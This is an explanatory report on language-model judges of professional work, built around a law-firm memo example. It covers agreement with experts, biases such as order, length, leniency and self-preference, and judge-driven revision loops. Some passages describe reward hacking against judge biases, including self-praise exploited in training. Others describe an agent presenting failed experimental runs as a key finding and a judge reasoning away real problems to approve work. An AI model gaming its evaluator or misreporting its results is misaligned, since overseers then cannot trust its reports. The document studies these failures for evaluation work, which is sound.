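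The judge therefore agreed with the human graders almost as closely as they agreed with one another, but neither level of agreement was very high. When the graders later reviewed the judge's work, they rated 96% of its grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. A firm may therefore get a much more favorable result if it only asks its partners whether the judge's marks look reasonable than if it has them score the memos first.

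Other studies have judges and experts mark individual criteria instead of whole pieces of work. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with experts on answers to 100 medical and 100 science questions, with about 3,200 pass/fail labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of one score for passes and one for fails. The score for passes is high only if the judge passes most of the criteria that the experts passed and most of its passes are correct. The score for fails works the same way.

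The three frontier judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. Mahmoud and colleagues place this within the range of agreement between people reported for PRBench and HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. The law firm's imaginary judge would score 84, which is higher than all three, so its error rates of 20% and 10% are not too pessimistic. An open-weight OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, did as well as the frontier judges, while the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

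The highest agreement comes from a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work in ten sectors, including law, finance and healthcare. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, had three experts grade one deliverable from each of 50 tasks. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, could open the files, look at rendered pages and inspect spreadsheet formulas. It agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criteria (kappa = 0.91).

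That result depends heavily on the rubrics. Each task has 71 criteria on average, and each criterion states the value or property the grader should find, so the judge doesn't need the original input files. For the client memo, one criterion might be "States that the notice period is ninety days". The experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, which suggests that the rubrics left almost no room for disagreement. For the comparison, Singh and colleagues kept only the more heavily weighted criteria and removed some redundant passing ones.

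For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours gathering the input files, producing a model solution and writing the rubric. That is worthwhile for a benchmark that many developers will use, but a law firm can't do it for every memo. The 96.2% agreement shows how well a current judge can apply a detailed rubric. Even with that rubric, the judge disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as another expert did.

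A judge can also rank work well while marking it far too harshly or too generously. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven judges marked 56 student projects that human teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's marks correlated most closely with the teaching assistants' marks, at 0.74, but averaged 41 points lower. Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks had a correlation of 0.69 and averaged 10 points lower.

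Opus would therefore be a reasonable choice for picking the better of two drafts, but with a pass mark based on the assistants' scale, it would fail much acceptable work. The judges had a slightly different rubric and no report of what happened when the students' code ran, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The assistants may also have been generous. But correlation alone would not have revealed the gap in scores, because it doesn't change when a judge takes 40 points off every project.

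### When experts disagree with each other

A good judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat the experts' agreement as a ceiling. Suppose that every expert in the GDPval comparisons has the same chance of matching the profession's consensus on every task, that experts depart from it independently, and that there are no ties. Two experts who agree with each other 71% of the time would then each match the consensus about 82% of the time. A judge that always gave the consensus view would also agree with any one expert about 82% of the time, so a judge that only matched the experts' 71% would not be perfect. OpenAI's judge, at 66%, would match the consensus about 75% of the time. These assumptions are crude, since some comparisons are harder than others.

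Two partners may disagree about whether a memo is clear enough for the client, and both views may be defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that the usual way of testing a judge fails in such cases. Developers normally make each rater choose one answer, combine the choices into a single label treated as correct, and count how often the judge matches it. Raters' choices can differ because they hold different opinions, because their attention lapses, or because a rater who finds both answers reasonable has to pick one.

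Forcing a choice between pass and fail can make the worse judge look better. Suppose that 70 of 100 memos are plainly clear or plainly unclear, and that either verdict is defensible for the other 30. The partner who grades them is strict and fails all 30 borderline memos. Judge A is right about the 70 plain cases but passes the borderline ones, so it agrees with the partner 70% of the time. Judge B gets 10 of the plain cases wrong but fails all the borderline ones, so it agrees 90% of the time. The firm would choose judge B, even though it made 10 clear mistakes and judge A made none.

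Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. The partner would then mark both "pass" and "fail" for the 30 borderline memos, and judge A would rank higher. A "maybe" option can serve the same purpose if raters know to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In a test of five commercial models that rated whether online comments were toxic, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that accounts for this kind of disagreement. Rating toxicity is very different from assessing legal drafting, but borderline cases are at least as common when judging whether a memo is persuasive or well organised.

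Disagreement among human graders also affects the correction for the pass rate, because Lee and colleagues assume that graders agree or that a rule set in advance settles their differences. If 40 memos are plainly good, 20 are borderline and 40 are plainly bad, the "true" share of good memos could be from 40% to 60%, depending on how the firm treats the borderline ones. The partners have to decide what standard they want, because more grading cannot settle this.

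### Consistency and correctness

A firm without expert grades can check whether its judge scores the same answer consistently, though consistent scores can still be wrong. Some judges' scores vary from one attempt to the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each answer ten times at a setting that allows some randomness, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer. Averaging several ratings would reduce this noise.

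It would not correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Norman and colleagues ran their judges repeatedly with randomness set as low as possible. A small Alibaba model, Qwen 3 8B, was almost perfectly consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so a judge that ignored position would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen chose one position 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct, its kappa was only 0.29.

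A judge that does well on one kind of work may do badly on another. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, but second from last on JudgeBench. Its kappa was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench (0.47 against 0.49) and far lower on JudgeBench (0.28 against 0.88). Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. A law firm would learn more from testing the judge on a sample of its own memos than from either benchmark.

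A judge's verdicts can also be stable because it detects few changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on pairs of texts that differed only in style or in one small point of substance. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the substance changed. They usually detected when a claim had become broader, but largely missed when one had become more definite. In the client memo, a judge could therefore miss a change from "you may be able to terminate" to "you can terminate", which a partner would want it to flag.

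Agreement among several judges is somewhat better evidence than one judge's agreement with itself, but judges can share mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three frontier judges as a reference panel to check the judge used in training. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. But when all three rejected a criterion, their joint verdict matched the experts no better than a single member's did, with macro-F1 scores of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The two tests used different answers and measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, if the three had made unrelated mistakes, combining their verdicts should have helped.

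In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to calibration, which turns a judge's raw scores into estimates with stated uncertainty. They argue that calibration can reveal how unreliable a judge is but cannot make it independent of the model it is grading. If a judge prefers writing like its own, calibration produces a more precise estimate of what that judge prefers. They think independence comes mainly from checks the agent cannot influence, such as a test that runs the code or a measurement the agent never sees.

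Their claim that calibration adds no new information is too strong when the calibration uses fresh expert grades, because those grades come from outside the model. But the grades improve the firm's estimate of the average, not the individual verdicts. From the partners' sample, the firm can learn that about 12 of the 48 memos the judge passed are bad, but not which ones. An agent that submits one of them still receives a pass and has no reason to revise it.

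## Systematic biases of model judges

From the partners' sample, the law firm learns how often its judge is wrong. To improve the judge, it also needs to know which features of a memo mislead it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

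Noise averages out over repeated readings, but bias remains because it depends on some feature of the work, such as its length, and pushes the score in the same direction every time.

Suppose a memo with a confident opening deserves a 6. One judge's scores scatter around 6 with a typical error of one point, while another judge adds a point to any memo that opens confidently. On a single reading, both are off by about a point. Averaging 25 readings cuts the first judge's typical error to 0.2 points, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, but the second judge's average is still 7. An agent can learn to gain the extra point by writing confident openings, but it has no way to exploit random errors. Wahi also argues that a consistent error gives an optimiser something to exploit.

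Harmful biases depend on something that differs between drafts or that the agent can change. A bias that adds one point to every memo does little harm, because the ranking stays the same and the firm can raise its pass mark.

To measure a bias, researchers try to hold quality fixed and change one feature. They swap the order of two answers, pad one with repetition, or compare different judges' assessments of the same text. Crude tricks such as padding fooled most judges in 2023 but seem to work less well now. Judges still overlook serious defects in tidy work and reject valid answers that are worded unexpectedly. The evidence that judges are swayed by answer order or prefer their own output is more mixed, and results vary greatly between judges.

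### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two drafts may choose differently if their order changes. One plausible cause is that a language model reads from left to right, so it reads the second draft in light of the first but not the other way round. Judges often prefer the first draft, though, and the reading order doesn't explain why.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave model judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, and an early version of Claude did so on only 24%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%.

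Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran a larger test on four families of open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Models from each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Swapping the order reversed the judges' verdicts on 55.4% of pairs overall and on 78.8% for the Gemma judge.

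Indecision alone can't produce a rate that high. If order has no effect and a judge picks draft X with probability p on each reading, the chance that its two readings disagree is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one-half, where it equals 50%. A higher rate means that the order itself is affecting the verdicts.

The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Together with the reversal rate, this implies that nearly all the reversals favoured the first answer. If the law firm used such a judge and always listed the agent's new draft first, a new draft no better than the old one would win about 78% of the time, and the drafts would seem to improve steadily even if they didn't.

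In tests by Norman and colleagues, the newer Qwen 3 8B favored one position 69% of the time, so it must have reversed its verdict on at least about 38% of pairs when their order was swapped. Qwen 3 8B is a small model, and Awuni and colleagues' judges are two years old, so these figures don't establish how much order affects the best current judges.

The standard remedy is to ask for each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the judge picks a different answer the second time. This cancels the advantage of coming first but doubles the number of verdicts, so comparing every pair among five drafts would take 20 instead of ten. It also discards information, because a bias toward the first answer may hide a real but weak preference. With the judges in *Who Judges Matters*, more than half of all comparisons would end as ties.

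Scoring each draft separately avoids the problem because the prompt contains only one draft. The firm then has to deal with tied scores and a judge that may score too generously.

### Length

Length bias is a tendency to score a longer answer higher when the extra text adds nothing. Long answers are often more complete, so a judge trained on people's preferences can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Rubrics can make this bias worse. If most criteria list things a memo should contain, every extra paragraph is another chance to earn points, and only a negative criterion can take points away.

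Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether model judges prefer answers padded with repetition. They took 23 answers that contained lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original one. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

The strongest judge of 2023 already resisted plain repetition. A 2024 study by Szymanski and colleagues, in which GPT-4 favored detailed health advice, suggests that relevant but unnecessary detail is harder to resist. Wang and colleagues still list length bias among the weaknesses that models have exploited in recent training systems.

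Public rankings handle the problem with statistics. AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares chatbots' answers, publishes length-controlled win rates. These use an estimate of how much differences in length affect the verdicts to calculate how often each chatbot would win if the answers were equally long. The correction applies to averages over many answers, so it wouldn't help the law firm decide whether one memo is too long. It can also remove credit that an answer deserves, as when a memo is longer because it includes a paragraph on the supplier's reading of clause 14 that improves it.

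For a memo, a word limit is simpler. A script can enforce it before the judge reads anything, so the agent gains nothing by exceeding it. To check for length bias within the limit, the firm can pad a few old memos with repetition and score both versions.

### Polish over substance

Judges sometimes give high scores to work that looks professional but has serious defects. Wahi describes three examples from a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5.

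One repository was a backend service that reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. Another was a user interface component that kept listening for events after the program removed it from the screen, which wastes memory and causes errors. The judge gave it 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2.

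The remaining repository contained live passwords, and its code silently discarded every error. The judge gave this one a 4 as well and praised its error handling as defensive. Defensive code anticipates failures and deals with them, but this code hid them. Wahi points out that the judge had examined the relevant lines and understood them well enough to describe them, so telling it to read more carefully would not have helped. A judge could make the same mistake by praising a memo as decisive when it never mentions the supplier's reading of clause 14.

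Wahi chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors occur. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* provides a better measure. The judges it tested usually ignored changes of style but often missed changes of substance. Judges therefore seem to give little extra credit for cosmetic edits. The larger problem is that they deduct too little for defects, so a tidy memo with a serious error keeps most of the marks it earned for being tidy.

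Wahi tried rules that cap the score when a known defect is present, but they did not improve exact agreement, even though they targeted defects found in the first two repositories. A cap only takes effect if the judge recognises the defect, so a judge that treats discarded errors as a safety feature will never apply a cap for them. Scripts are safer for defects they can find, such as a password in the code or a notice period that doesn't match the contract.

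A judge can also give a trivial flaw more weight than a serious one. In one of Wahi's contract-review tests, a clause set an illegal initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal, well beyond what the company's contract policy allowed. The clause also had a stray semicolon in a passage about notice. The agent correctly flagged the term and renewal as the main violation, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. A human expert who reviewed the verdict concluded that the judge had ranked a typo above a three-year commercial commitment.

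Wahi lists this problem as unsolved and suggests ranking violations by severity in the rubric. The firm could do this in code with the scoring formula described earlier. If finding the illegal term has a weight of 10 and finding the semicolon a weight of 1, an agent that finds only the term scores 10/11, or 0.91, and passes at a threshold of 0.8. The firm would set how much each problem matters, leaving the judge to decide only whether the agent found it. This works for violations the firm can list in advance.

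### Leniency

Leniency is a judge's tendency to score work higher than experts do. One likely cause is that finding fault takes more reasoning than finding merit. A judge can see good headings at once, but it has to work out that a piece of code will run out of memory, and the score stays high if the judge misses this. Chatbot training that rewards agreeable answers may also contribute.

To measure a judge's leniency, the firm should subtract the expert's score from the judge's score for each memo and average the differences. A judge that scores every memo one point too high gets +1, while a judge that scores half of them one point too high and the rest one point too low gets 0. The average size of the errors can't distinguish these judges, because it ignores direction and is 1 for both. With pass/fail verdicts, the firm can compare the false-pass and false-fail rates.

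In an early version of Wahi's system, the judge gave mostly 4s and 5s and was wrong by 0.96 points on average. Scoring everything 3 would have given a smaller average error of 0.92 points.

Newer judges vary in leniency. Claude Opus 5.5 marked student projects far more harshly than the teaching assistants did, while *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent judges and identified two that gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad. A firm can't assume that its judge is too generous, or that scores will stay on the same scale after an upgrade.

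If the error is about the same for all work, the firm can move its pass mark to compensate. This doesn't work if the error varies. In the cases above, Wahi's judge scored the service that leaked memory three points too high and the interface component two points too high. Subtracting two points from every score would correct the component's score but leave the service's one point too high, and it would lower a sound repository's correct score of 4 to 2.

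Stricter wording is a weak remedy on present evidence, since it did less for Wahi's judge than putting the explanation before the score.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and that an early Claude gave its own answers a win rate about 25 points higher. The researchers had too little data to determine whether this was bias.

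A strong model may prefer its own work because the work is better, which makes self-preference bias hard to measure. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) criticises ordinary win rates for mixing bias with differences in quality. It warns that developers may deploy a biased judge because they assume a capable model must be objective.

Researchers have tried several ways to separate bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with a "gold" judgment, used as a stand-in for their true quality. If the judge gives its own memo an 8 and the gold score is 7, the difference is +1. Telling whether the judge favours itself also requires its errors on other models' memos, because it might give every memo an extra point.

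*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) starts from a different objection. A judge may vote for its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it, in which case it would probably accept another model's wrong answer too. The paper therefore measures

self-preference = average of (preference for the judge's own wrong answer − preference for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model)

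Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for a comparable model's wrong answers 37% of the time. Only the three-point difference is self-preference, and the rest is weak judging.

#### Favouring related models

Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favour their own model family. No judge saw its own answers, and a related model of a different size represented its family. They defined a judge's support for a family as the share of comparisons that the family won, counting a tie or a reversal as half a win.

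Awuni and colleagues compared judges on the same family's answers, checking whether Qwen gets more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. They did not compare the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families, because Qwen gave the best answers overall and even a fair judge would support it more.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family lift, in points | Result of the natural approach, in points |
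|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | +16 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | +6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | +6 |

(The Llama lift differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.) The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, but the natural approach makes the Qwen judge look highly biased and the Yi judge look neutral. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, which hid its judge's bias.

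The average lift was 6.7 points. The median gap between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points, so a lift of that size could easily reorder a ranking.

The same-family effect remained after controlling for human judgments of answer quality. Two researchers compared answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. When Awuni and colleagues added these judgments to their statistical model for the pairs they could match, the estimated effect went from 0.370 to 0.382. It should have shrunk if the judges had just been recognising better answers. The human labels were noisy, though, so they may not have captured some differences in quality.

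Familiarity explains more of the preference for same-family answers. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or word fragment, in a text. On average, the judges assigned a typical token a probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and about 25% in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the same-family effect fell by 61%. Being from the same family raised an answer's odds by about 35% before this adjustment and by 12% after it. This is consistent with judges favouring text written the way they would write, but it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

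These judges were weak by current standards. Where the two researchers agreed, the judges together matched them only 57% of the time.

#### Recent models

Evidence on whether newer judges favor their own selections is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models scored their own and each other's selections, and seven rated their own higher on average. The gap was significant for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated their own selections significantly lower than others'.

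Quality explained much of this pattern. Most judges gave high scores to models that made good selections, and models that made poor ones got low scores even from themselves. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference on any rubric dimension, although judges differed considerably from one another.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more advanced models were no less prone to self-preference, and some were more so. Both results can be true, because self-preference can average near zero when some judges favour their own work and others mark it down. A list of selections may also carry less of a model's style than a page of prose.

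In Epoch AI's tests on its staff's own work, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Recognition of quality can't explain this preference, but the models may have been unable to tell which work was better, or may favor model-written text in general. Separating these explanations would require the comparison from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, with the human work replaced by another model's work that is as flawed as the judge's own.

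An earlier round of the same project suggests how such a mistake could arise. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's house style and gave it many examples. The model included too much information for the graphic to communicate effectively, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. If a model's standard for a good chart is that it includes everything, the model will probably also rate the crowded one higher as a judge.

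#### When it matters and what helps

Self-preference should matter least when an agent revises its own memo, because the same model wrote both drafts and the judge would favour both. It matters more when the judge compares the agent's memo with a junior lawyer's, or when the firm uses the judge to choose between agents from rival developers. It can also raise every draft's score by a similar amount, so that a weak draft passes.

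The simplest remedy for favouritism is a judge from a different developer. In the test by Awuni and colleagues, that would have removed a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points, depending on the model family. But the new judge has its own faults. Gemma, for example, reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs. The new judge also may not be independent, because the agent's developer may have trained the agent on text that the judge's family produced.

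The firm should also remove anything that identifies the author. The title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* indicates that labels attributing work to the judge or to another model can bias the score. Removing these labels won't hide a familiar style, but *Beyond the Surface* found that changing the style of the text can reduce self-preference, as can changing the data used in the judge's later training.

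### Confident claims and self-praise

A judge may accept a draft's claims about its own quality. The agent could end its memo with "We have checked every statement above against the signed contract", and a judge without the contract might give credit for checking that never happened. The judge receives the agent's text and the firm's instructions in the same prompt, and it can mistake a claim about quality for evidence of quality.

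Wang and colleagues define self-praise bias as a judge's preference for text that contains explicit self-praise, and distinguish it from a preference for a warm tone, such as good wishes to the reader. They built these biases into a judge to study their effects, so their experiment doesn't measure how strong the biases are in ordinary judges. They note that other researchers have seen models exploit self-praise and flattery in real training systems.

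Their data also link self-praise to worse work, which helps to answer the possible defence of such judges that good work may deserve its confident tone. Early in the training of a small Qwen model on instruction-following tasks, before it had begun to exploit the bias, the odds of completing the task were only about half as high for answers containing self-praise as for answers without it. This figure depends on the accuracy of the standard judge that decided which answers had completed the task.

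Judges often miss edits that make a claim more definite, so they can also overlook unjustified certainty in work that contains no self-praise. Such a judge would not penalize an agent for removing "may" and "probably" from its memo, though it might not reward the agent either.

A model judge can mistake an agent's error for a result when the agent reports it confidently. Hong and colleagues describe one of Epoch's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge that read only the write-up would see a clear claim with a number attached, and would have to look at the experiment's settings or the empty outputs to find the error.

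The firm can test for this bias by adding a sentence of self-praise to 20 old memos and scoring them again. If the scores rise, a script can delete closing self-assessments before the judge reads the memo. That won't remove overconfident statements about the contract itself, which the judge can check only if it has the contract.

### Rigidity towards valid answers

Judges can also be too strict about wording. In another of Wahi's contract tests, the agent and a human reviewer both concluded that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent reasoned that a contractor can't control revenue and so can't deliver it, while the reviewer thought the document was the wrong type of contract for such a target. Both reasons are sound, but the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a stock phrase.

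This probably happens because the judge treats the reference answer as a template. A judge that Kumar and colleagues gave a reference summary seems to have done the same. To measure this rigidity, the firm can have its partners write several correct explanations of the same point and count how many the judge fails.

Replacing the model judge with a mechanical comparison can make matters worse. Wahi's system used one to check whether the agent had quoted the right part of a contract. It divided the number of distinct words shared by the agent's quotation and the reviewer's by the number that appeared in either, and required a score of at least 0.5. If the reviewer marks a passage with 60 distinct words and the agent quotes only the part that matters, which contains 25 of those words, the score is 25/60, or 0.42. The agent fails, although lawyers often quote this way.

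Wahi found no mechanical remedy for the judge's rigidity and lists it as an open problem. A rubric can list several acceptable reasons, or require that the agent's reason support the conclusion rather than match the reference. Either change gives the judge more discretion, so a lenient judge will accept bad reasons that sound good. When the firm tests such a rubric, it should include fluent but wrong explanations alongside correct ones in unusual words, and count both false passes and false fails.

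## Revising one piece of work on a judge's feedback

The most direct way to use a judge's verdict is to send the work back for revision. The agent drafts the client memo, the judge scores it against the rubric and lists the criteria it failed, and the agent revises it. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it, usually when the memo passes or the agent reaches the round limit.

The memo improves only if the judge finds real faults and the agent fixes them without damaging what was already good. Either step can fail while the judge's score keeps rising.

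### Anthropic's Outcomes

In May 2026 Anthropic opened its version of this loop, called Outcomes, to developers. After each draft, a fresh judge in its own context window checks the work against the developer's rubric. If the draft fails, the agent receives the judge's explanation and revises. The limit is three rounds by default and 20 at most, according to Anthropic's documentation. An agent that reaches the limit stops with its current draft, so the loop can end without the work passing.

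*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) includes a complete run. The agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars, covering seven topics and supporting each source with a word-for-word quotation. The rubric was stricter than the task. Where the task asked for a named operator's finances, the rubric required the profit or loss from the company's most recent annual or quarterly report, cited to the official filing. The judge was the same model as the agent and had the same tools, so it could open every cited page and search for the quotation.

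The first draft failed on two topics. It gave no figure for demand charges, the fees a utility adds for peak power use, and it cited a news site for how much money the operator EVgo lost. The agent added a figure for demand charges and replaced the news site with a document from the regulator's website. The judge rejected that source too, because it was a press release that EVgo had filed as an attachment. The third draft cited EVgo's annual report and passed, 13 minutes after the start.

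The third draft should have failed under the rubric. The run took place in early May 2026, when EVgo should already have filed its report for 2025, but the brief gave the company's loss for 2024. The quotation offered as support was only the heading of a financial table and didn't contain the loss. The judge noticed a fine distinction between two kinds of filing but missed both of these problems, so a run meant to demonstrate the loop ended in a minor false pass.

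Nowicki and Bhat warn that a judge will approve everything unless the rubric forces it to produce evidence. If the law firm's rubric requires only that the memo cover the notice period, the judge can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the memo without opening the contract. A better rubric would require the judge to quote the clause that sets the period. They also recommend prescribing the form of the feedback, since the agent has nothing else to work from, and listing what the judge should ignore, so that it doesn't return a sound memo over style. In their view, a judge that is too strict adds an extra round, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version still in place.

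Anthropic reports that agents using Outcomes succeeded at up to 10 percentage points more tasks than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On its internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word files and 10.1% for slides. These figures don't separate the effect of the judge's feedback from the effect of the extra work agents do when they try again. Some customers already use the judge to filter output. For example, Spiral, a writing service, scores each draft against its editorial principles and the user's voice, and returns only the drafts that pass.

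### A judge with taste

In March 2026, Anthropic described how Rajasekaran, who works there, had tried a similar loop on web design. Agents that assessed their own designs praised them confidently, even when a person could see that the designs were mediocre. A separate judge also tended to be generous, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make that judge sceptical than to make the designing agent critical of its own work.

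The rubric had four criteria. Design quality was whether the page felt like a coherent whole with its own mood. Originality was whether it showed deliberate choices instead of templates and the usual signs of AI work, such as purple gradients over white cards. Craft covered spacing, contrast and typography, and functionality covered whether visitors could find what they needed. Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality. The judge received examples with detailed scores, and it opened each page in a browser before writing its critique. Runs had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

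Scores rose and then levelled off. In one run, the ninth version of a page for a Dutch art museum was polished but predictable, with a dark design. In the tenth, the agent discarded that design and built a 3D room with paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries. If the run had ended at the first good page, the agent would not have built the room.

Later versions were generally better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. Designs also tended to become more complicated as the agent responded to criticism. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the rubric made the pages look more alike. At the law firm, a rubric that defines good memos as decisive could similarly make them all sound decisive, even where the contract leaves room for doubt.

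The first versions, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than those of an agent without the criteria. Both the agent and the judge had the criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the agent the standard. These results rest on one person's preferences, without blind ratings, but Rajasekaran had no obvious reason to report liking the middle versions better.

When Rajasekaran moved on to building whole applications, the judge found real problems, then reasoned that they were not serious and approved the work. Correcting this took several rounds of reading the judge's logs and rewriting its prompt. With a newer model, the judge became unnecessary for tasks the agent could already do reliably, but it still helped with harder ones. It also couldn't help with results it couldn't perceive, such as the sound of one application, a music program, because Claude cannot hear.

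### Whether a model can correct itself

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can improve its own answer without new information. In early methods such as Self-Refine (2023), a model criticises its answer and then revises it. The developers of these methods reported gains. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models revising this way often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems and sometimes made them worse.

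Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that some of the early gains from self-correction depended on telling the model which answers were wrong. A model that revises only wrong answers can't spoil right ones, so its score can't fall. Song notes in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) that a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no study in which models successfully corrected themselves using feedback from prompted models, except in tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction.

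Newer tests show that the benefit of revising without outside feedback depends on whether the model can check its work. Stav and colleagues had five models answer and then revise this way. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model looks for true and false values that satisfy a formula. These solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

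Claude Haiku 4.5 did even worse in Codenames, a word-association game with no single right clue. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell, while the other four models improved slightly. Stav and colleagues also found little or no gain on tasks that were hard to verify and needed little reasoning, such as recommending films. They didn't test long-form writing, but most of the client memo is just as hard to verify.

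*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests revision on 1,000 problems, including bar-exam questions and humanities essays. Each problem has about ten yes-or-no criteria and counts as solved only if the answer meets them all. Revising on its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 34 models, went from 29.5% solved in the first round to 31.3% in the fifth. With feedback after each round on which criteria it had failed, it reached 94.7%.

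The most useful result falls between those two: Gemini reached 75.8% when Lee and colleagues gave it the full list of criteria without revealing which ones it had failed. It could make most of the repairs once it knew what to look for. When models were told about only half of the criteria, they addressed those and made little progress on the rest. The cheapest improvement for the law firm is therefore to show the agent the rubric before paying for a judge.

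The 94.7% overstates what an ordinary judge could achieve, because the feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score. The firm's judge will miss some faults and report others that don't exist. Unaided revision generally failed, but it helped somewhat in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini gained 5.0.

### What a separate judge adds when it is the same model

Models can often correct an error that they overlook in their own output, so using the same model as agent and judge may help even though it seems to add no knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. The 14 open models tested, none trained for reasoning, reliably corrected the user's errors but showed an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for the same errors in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after that text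 reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge but were failing to use it.

Models don't always have this blind spot. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' chains of reasoning and found that models could recover from them within the same answer, even without special training in reasoning. But a separate judge doesn't depend on this ability, because it receives the draft as somebody else's text and doesn't see the arguments that led the agent to its choices. Nowicki and Bhat add that an agent won't reopen a source it has already cited, whereas a judge with only the rubric and the document has to open it.

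How much this helps is uncertain. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the results with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false complaints.

| What the reviewer saw | F1 | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| The work alone, in a fresh session | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| The whole history, first review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
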